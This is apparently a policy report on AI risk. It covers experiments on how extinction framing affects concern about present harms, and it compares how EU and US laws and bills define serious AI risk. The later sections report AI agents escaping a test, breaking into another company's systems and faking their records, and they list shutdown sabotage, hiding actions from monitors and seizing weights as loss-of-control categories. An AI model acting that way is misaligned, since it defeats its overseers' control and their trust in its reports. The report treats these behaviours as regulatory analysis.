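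Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the fear of AI and the nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI, to $25.2 billion. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks, so their prominence in AI debates needs no special explanation. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period he vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's executive order also covered present harms. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that extinction risk diverts attention from present harms is largely unsupported, because attention to both can grow together.

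Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Both legislative examples are American. The paper also acknowledges that some trade-offs are real. An official worried about bias might pay for cleaner training data, which an official worried about runaway AI might consider useless.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that we should care about both present and future risks, and about the connections between them. An individual can easily do that, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. The argument that discussing extinction diverts attention from present harms could therefore be wrong about individuals and right about institutions, and the largest experiments so far have only tested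 individuals.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

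Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely it was within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who had read extinction headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing 69 effects that don't exist would produce three or four "significant" results by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

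| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
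| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made readers think AI slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. A 0.28-point rise in the average is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 each moving up one point while the rest keep the same answer. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose slightly. In the June study, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

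The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the significance threshold, and the fall was larger than the increase in fear of existential harm in June on the same ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June study partly to check the earlier results, and the fall did not recur. The June estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so it is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Chance may explain the difference, but so might the way the studies were run. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated only one statement of each type, whereas those in June rated all of them.

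Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. This is odd, because they were supposed to assume that each outcome had happened, and human extinction would surely be worse than biased software. They may have lowered their ratings for extinction because they thought it unlikely, which would suggest that people find it hard to judge severity separately from probability, even when asked to.

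Some people who worry about extinction treat the distraction claim as refuted. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes had no obvious reason to want this result, since she called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. She concluded more narrowly, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her participants, like the experts who rated 24 risks, could give every danger a high score.

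### Which warnings people say would move them

People can become more afraid of extinction from AI without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would lead the public to demand rules on AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and accept that AI could cause human extinction.

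A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 was designed to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

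In this test, a message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling, and zero if they picked it equally often as both. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored very well and had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

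This method shows only which messages people prefer, not whether any of the 18 would move them to act. Respondents did not sign a petition or write to anyone, and the survey lacked a control group that saw no messages. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Jobs, the most popular theme, might therefore prompt few people to write to Congress.

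Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. They took these explanations from earlier psychological research, and the message test can't show which is right. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk, so avoiding reminders of death can't be the whole explanation. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

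Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. People who fear extinction would then be talking about present harms, which is nearly the reverse of what critics accuse the industry of doing. The strategy could fail if a legislature responds to parents' fears with rules on chatbots for children but does nothing about loss of control.

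### Experiments on officials

The best experiment on politicians took place a year before ChatGPT's release and did not mention extinction. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, background on the think tank, and emphasized either the ethics of AI or economic and technological competition.

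One story was about growing competition between the US and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked links to more material, registered for a webinar on AI for state legislators, or attended it.

Compared with background on the think tank, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information increased it by 28 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to a story. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with the ethical framing as with the economic one (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). This fits poorly with the idea that Americans care about competition and Europeans about rights, at least for state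 legislators in 2021.

A click measures attention, possibly a staff member's, and doesn't show that the legislator agreed with the message or voted differently. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and also in states with less experience of AI legislation.

Attention from legislators can also have drawbacks for campaigners. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that early AI bills attracted support from both parties partly because nobody had yet settled what kind of problem AI was. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions. If so, the story of a wrongful arrest may get a legislator's attention but also draw AI into the parties' existing fight over policing.

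*Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* reports the only experiment in both the US and the EU that is known to have included officials. It is part of Kulani Abendroth-Dias's doctoral thesis, which the Geneva Graduate Institute's page *Kulani Abendroth-Dias* dates to 2024. Abendroth-Dias first interviewed 65 AI experts and government officials, then ran a survey experiment with 1,310 people in the EU and the US, including policymakers, their advisers, technology regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. Each participant read about one of several types of risk, including disinformation, job loss and children's safety online.

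Descriptions of disinformation and child safety affected conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than they affected liberals' attitudes. Liberals already supported regulation more strongly. One of the risks that influenced conservatives was thus disinformation, which is usually described as a European concern. The published summary combines officials' responses with everyone else's, so readers can't tell whether officials react differently from the public. It names three risks, and none of them is extinction or loss of control.

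More recent work has included more EU citizens but has not filled that gap. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy to study why AI has not become a polarising political issue, focusing on AI's economic effects.

### From readers to laws

The form of the diversion argument that matters most for policy concerns what governments spend their time and money on, and these experiments reveal little about that. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals become distracted, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

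The research on extinction risk has also included almost no EU citizens. All of Hoes and Gilardi's participants lived in the US or Britain, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages only on Americans. People in the EU may react differently to the same headline, especially if they believe that the AI Act already deals with the risk.

Most of the experiments measured the effect of a single exposure, whereas officials have heard competing warnings for years. Longer exposure may do more. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience listened to about an hour of argument and questions, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised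 their estimate, and two lowered it. If ministers resemble the newcomers, a good briefing could change their minds, while specialists in the AI Office might barely react. But the study had no comparison group, and it can't show how long the change lasted because people answered the second survey straight after the event.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared how the American public and federal policymakers talked about AI over time. Policymakers' attention to AI tended to follow public discussion of it only when that discussion was about economics, not ethics. This offers some support for campaigning on jobs, but the comparison can't prove that the public influenced policymakers, since both may have been reacting to the same news.

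The largest gap in these experiments is competition for legislative time. In the last working days before the 2026 elections, members of the US House did not have time for full debates on data centres, deepfakes and extinction, even if they worried about all three. Researchers could test this competition directly by briefing officials on either extinction or present harms, chosen at random, and then asking them to divide a fixed number of hearing days or a fixed budget among several AI problems. No published experiment appears to have done this in Washington or Brussels. Recruiting enough officials would be difficult, because when Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take their survey, only 129 offices did.

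## What the laws count as a serious risk

AI laws show some of the dangers that officials chose to address. A statute is better evidence than a speech in one respect, because companies have to obey it and legislators had to agree on its wording. But it is weaker evidence of what any one legislator believes, because legislators vote for compromises and may leave out a danger that another law already covers.

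As of early December 2026, the EU has a general law on AI, the AI Act. California has a law on catastrophes involving frontier models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US has no federal law of that kind, only bills, executive orders and a voluntary agreement with six companies.

### Uses and models in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, collecting faces from the internet in bulk to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils. A longer list of "high-risk" uses covers choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit, policing and influencing how people vote. Companies that make high-risk systems must check their data for bias, manage foreseeable risks and let people oversee the results. Nearly all of this concerns concrete harms,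 such as Margrethe Vestager's example of a bank that judges mortgage applicants by race.

The Commission's first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them as generative AI spread, according to the scholarly note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 3, such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' wide use or the harm they could foreseeably do, and must be able to spread through the many products that companies build on the model.

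The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Developers in this group must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The evaluations should include adversarial testing, particularly before a model first goes on the market, according to the text of *Recital 114* published by Mishcon de Reya.

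*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists the dangers legislators had in mind, including weapons, hacking, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves, bias, privacy breaches and disinformation. The phrase about control is a vaguer version of "loss of control", and the recital doesn't mention extinction. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that harms a whole city, community or field of activity. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties by themselves.

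The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which came out in July 2025, is much more specific. A developer that signs its safety chapter must analyse four risks for each of its most capable models:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help that lets less skilled people attack.
- Loss of control. The code mentions deception, power-seeking and self-improvement among the possible sources.
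- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Under the last heading, a foreign government's deepfake campaign could count, but a single false post would not. Discrimination, privacy and the environment appear only among examples of other risks that a developer should consider. So for the most powerful models, the code puts loss of control ahead of discrimination. This is evidence of the priorities of the technical experts who wrote the code and the Commission officials who approved it, but much weaker evidence of the priorities of MEPs, who never voted on it.

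Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the duties in the AI Act apply to all of them, so a company that rejects the code has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Axios reported that the EU wants several independent checks on a model, whereas the US relies mainly on internal or industry standards.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

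The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first substantial amendment to the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It mainly delayed the rules on high-risk uses, which were about to apply. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products such as machines. Stand-alone systems include AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review.

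The amendment loosened parts of the act, but from 2 December 2026 it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also makes it easier for companies to lawfully process personal data when they look for bias, and it expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

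SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026. Developers of frontier models have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began on the general date. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

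The Commission can already enforce rules that cover loss of control, while the AI Act's rules on hiring software won't apply for another year. Going by the common account of Europe, one would expect the opposite order. The Commission argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, and the Omnibus was part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on European business. The delay therefore doesn't mean that officials worry more about runaway AI than about discrimination. Older laws on data protection and discrimination also still apply to hiring software.

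### Disinformation has its own law

Officials in Brussels who worry about disinformation rely mostly on the Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online platforms. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four groups of risk: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to health, children and well-being. They must then take reasonable steps, which can include labelling deepfakes, to reduce those risks. The Commission can fine those that don't up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

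The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for things that platforms spread rather than things that a capable model might do. Under the Act, a platform has to remove a lie only if another law makes it illegal, for instance as defamation or incitement. For other false videos, it can comply by recommending them less often or labelling them.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

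California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much narrower definition of serious risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

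California thus treats loss of control as a possible cause of catastrophe, while the AI Act's recital and the EU's Code of Practice treat it as a danger in itself. Under California's definition, a model's escape would not count as a catastrophe if it did little damage. Disinformation and discrimination are almost entirely outside that definition, since they rarely injure 50 people in one incident or destroy property.

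SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Both thresholds could miss a very capable model trained efficiently. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, while California would have to amend its statute to cover it.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer chooses its own precautions and its own limits for what counts as dangerous, so the state can more easily punish a developer for violating its framework than for writing a weak one.

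The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale. Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and lowered the threshold to more than 50 people. New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

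Illinois's SB 315 follows a similar pattern and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. The audits start in 2028. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that California has since added a law telling a state agency to designate organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models, but that neither of the state's two new safety laws requires developers to have a kill switch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making companies write and publish safety frameworks. The EU's code takes the same approach.

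In September 2026 federal rules on frontier models were voluntary, but California's SB 53 had bound the state's large developers for eight months, and most of the leading American companies are based there. According to Common Dreams, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that month that "the only protections the US has in place are completely voluntary", which was true only of federal rules.

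### American laws on present harms

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the only enacted federal law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The EU's ban of December 2026 targets the tools that make such images, but both laws treat the same harm as serious.

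Fraud and election fakes have had less attention from Congress. A bill against AI impersonation with intent to defraud had not advanced past introduction by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). States have passed laws on election deepfakes, though the First Amendment limits which of those laws can stand. Some states also regulate bias. Illinois, the state with the strictest audits for catastrophic risks, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that discriminates against workers or applicants. The EU's rule on hiring software will take effect almost two years after Illinois's.

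### What Congress is considering

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Five other proposals address frontier models, and none of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) and *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) describe the other two.

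| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Lori Trahan has revised it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte | Audits and incident reports; power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff's bill, new in December | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
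| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee; sponsors Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran | Companies must be able to shut systems down; Homeland Security can order it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee; sponsors Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Permanent ban; pause on some advanced models; prison terms of up to 20 years |

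Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions a different SAFE AI Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, so readers need the sponsor as well as the title to tell the two bills apart.

The bills define danger differently. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, in almost the same words. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from an AI's unintended conduct. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it also covers several kinds of loss of control that harm nobody, such as a system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

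The SAFE AI Act goes further still. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation restrict growth in AI capabilities before anything has gone wrong. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to take effect, a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

Only the Sanders and Casar bill includes the destruction of humanity in its definitions. Its ban covers systems that could plan and carry out actions to destroy humanity or take away human control, Tom's Guide reports. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria in the definition, including the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. Existing models have already got into secured systems this way. Unless the bill requires a system to meet several criteria, courts would have to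 decide whether the ban on "superintelligence" covers models that companies already sell.

Another draft, by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hindustan Times reported that Klobuchar described the bill as a response to nuclear and biological threats, although the sponsors' negotiations sped up after Coxon's warning about extinction.

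All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders intends to revive his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But he has said he favours kill switches, according to Hindustan Times, so Lieu and Moran's bill may have a better chance with him than the others.

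### The White House and state laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. By early February the department's task force had not publicly acted against any state, according to Mondaq. Congress could go further, because a federal statute can override state laws directly.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in matters such as audits and incident reports, Broadband Breakfast reports. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state rules for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that its wording could cover all three state frontier laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the FRONTIER Act would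 cancel state laws immediately and permanently, years before the private auditors meant to replace them were ready.

By December the politics had changed. Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger ones. If one passed, California's rules could become a national minimum. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in place unless a court strikes them down.

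Trump's own measures are voluntary. His June order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release and expressly creates no licensing requirement. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord in which six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump calls the approach "self-policing".

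Two weeks after Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax, his administration had companies promise controls against models hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord shows that the White House takes some kinds of loss of control seriously, but it includes no penalty for companies that miss a deadline.

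### Three events under both systems

Suppose three things happen in both Europe and the US. A campaign group floods social media with fake videos of a candidate a week before an election. An AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Terrorists use a chatbot's expert help to make a chemical weapon and kill 60 people. The table shows whether the model's developer would have to report each event, and adds a smaller version of the chemical attack to show how much the thresholds matter.

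| Event | EU, under the Code of Practice | California, under SB 53 | Proposed AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake election videos | Only if they led to a breach of fundamental rights law | No | No |
| Agent escapes a test and breaks into a company | Probably, within 5 days, if the model is on the market | Arguable | No, if it happened during structured testing |
| Chemical attack, 60 dead | Yes, within 10 days | Yes, within 15 days | Only if the AI's own unintended conduct caused the deaths |
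| Chemical attack, 30 dead and few injured | Yes, within 10 days | Probably not | Only if the AI's own unintended conduct caused the deaths |

Before the election, the AI Act requires the company whose tool made the fake videos to mark them as AI-made in a way that software can detect. The campaign group must also tell viewers that the videos are fakes. But the act exempts people who use AI privately and not for work, so a lone enthusiast who made the same videos at home might not break any of its rules. The largest platforms should have prepared for the problem in their yearly assessments. After the election, national authorities can fine the group for hiding the videos' origin, and the Commission can investigate a platform that did nothing. Neither can punish anyone under these laws merely for lying about the candidate.

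In the US the answer depends on the state. The group would have to disclose the fakes in Arizona and would risk prosecution in Minnesota, while judges have struck down California's and Hawaii's bans. The candidate could sue for defamation anywhere, though probably not in time to affect the vote. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-made voices need the recipient's consent, so the group could break federal law by phoning voters with a fake voice but not by posting a fake video. The state laws on frontier models don't apply, because the videos kill nobody and destroy no property.

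The agent that escaped in the real case used two of OpenAI's models, including an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act may not cover the prototype, because the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies. The Commission could answer that its guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and that a company planning to sell a model must manage its risks from then on.

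If the act applies, OpenAI would have to assess the risk of losing control and protect its systems before the test. Under the code, which OpenAI signed, it would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could ask for OpenAI's records and require changes.

California's law is clearer about the period before the escape than about what followed. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, including models that get around oversight. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. It must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the behaviour occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

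OpenAI's test prompted its models to hack, but it wasn't designed to make agents fake their records, as some did. California could therefore argue that the exception doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that agents trying to cheat on a test did not make mass death more likely. A regulator who wanted to know about near misses would prefer the EU's rule, if it covered the prototype.

The Kill Switch Act might not cover the breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The breach began during a test, and Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors may have wanted to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely in the laboratory, which is sensible, but the exception as written could also protect a company when the effects of a test spread outside the laboratory.

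A developer selling in the EU must test whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, and must reduce that risk before release. In California, a large developer must do much the same under its own published framework. The main difference before an attack is that the EU's AI Office can evaluate the model and require the company to restrict it, while California mostly checks whether the company did what it said it would do.

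If someone uses an AI model in an attack, one death is enough to require a report in the EU. In California, the attack has to harm more than 50 people, because the reporting duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The EU withdrew its proposed AI liability law, but its revised rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to goods sold after 9 December 2026. Victims in the US would have to rely mostly on state law for compensation. The US government could restrict the model without new legislation, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable, although Congress designed those controls for a different purpose. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary an explicit power to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

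An attack that killed everyone would exceed every threshold in the table, but no one would survive to report it. Only duties that apply before an attack can reduce the risk of extinction, and most of those depend on the developer recognising the danger in its own model.

### How far framing explains the laws

The way legislators framed AI risk has clearly affected how they defined it. Those who focused on catastrophes defined serious risk by deaths and financial damage, which leaves out disinformation and discrimination. The AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which could cover nearly everyone's concerns, and Recital 110 reads as if each negotiator had added one.

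But comparing only the AI Act with SB 53 exaggerates the difference, because Europeans put many kinds of danger into one law and Americans spread them over several. California, for example, also has laws on AI watermarks and on disclosing training data. A fairer comparison would include all the rules that bind a company in each place. It would show smaller gaps on bias and privacy, though the gap on disinformation would remain, much of it because of court rulings.

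Public talk about extinction is an even poorer guide to the law. EU law now requires developers to address loss of control, although few MEPs mentioned it while they were writing the AI Act. Members of Congress have talked about the end of humanity since 2023 but have passed no law on frontier models. Loss of control may have entered EU law through international talks. Recital 110 attributes its list of risks to "international approaches", and negotiators settled the act in December 2023, a month after 28 countries and the EU had discussed the same dangers at Bletchley. Independent experts then made loss of control one of the code's four main risks. The views of a few dozen drafters probably mattered more than what politicians told the public about AI.

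Timing also helped the EU, which was already negotiating a bill when ChatGPT appeared and could add a chapter to it. Congress had to start from nothing, and its two parties disagreed about whether to override state laws.

How policymakers frame the risk seems to matter most for the remedy they propose. Sanders and Casar describe a threat to humanity and want a permanent ban. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act describe catastrophes defined by a threshold and want audits. European legislators who think in terms of products and rights want tests before sale, labels and fines. In some cases the remedy may shape the framing, since a politician who already wants to stop AI companies has good reason to talk about extinction. The SAFE AI Act would limit the pace of AI development without banning superintelligence, and it has a Republican sponsor, which the Sanders and Casar bill does not appear to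 have.
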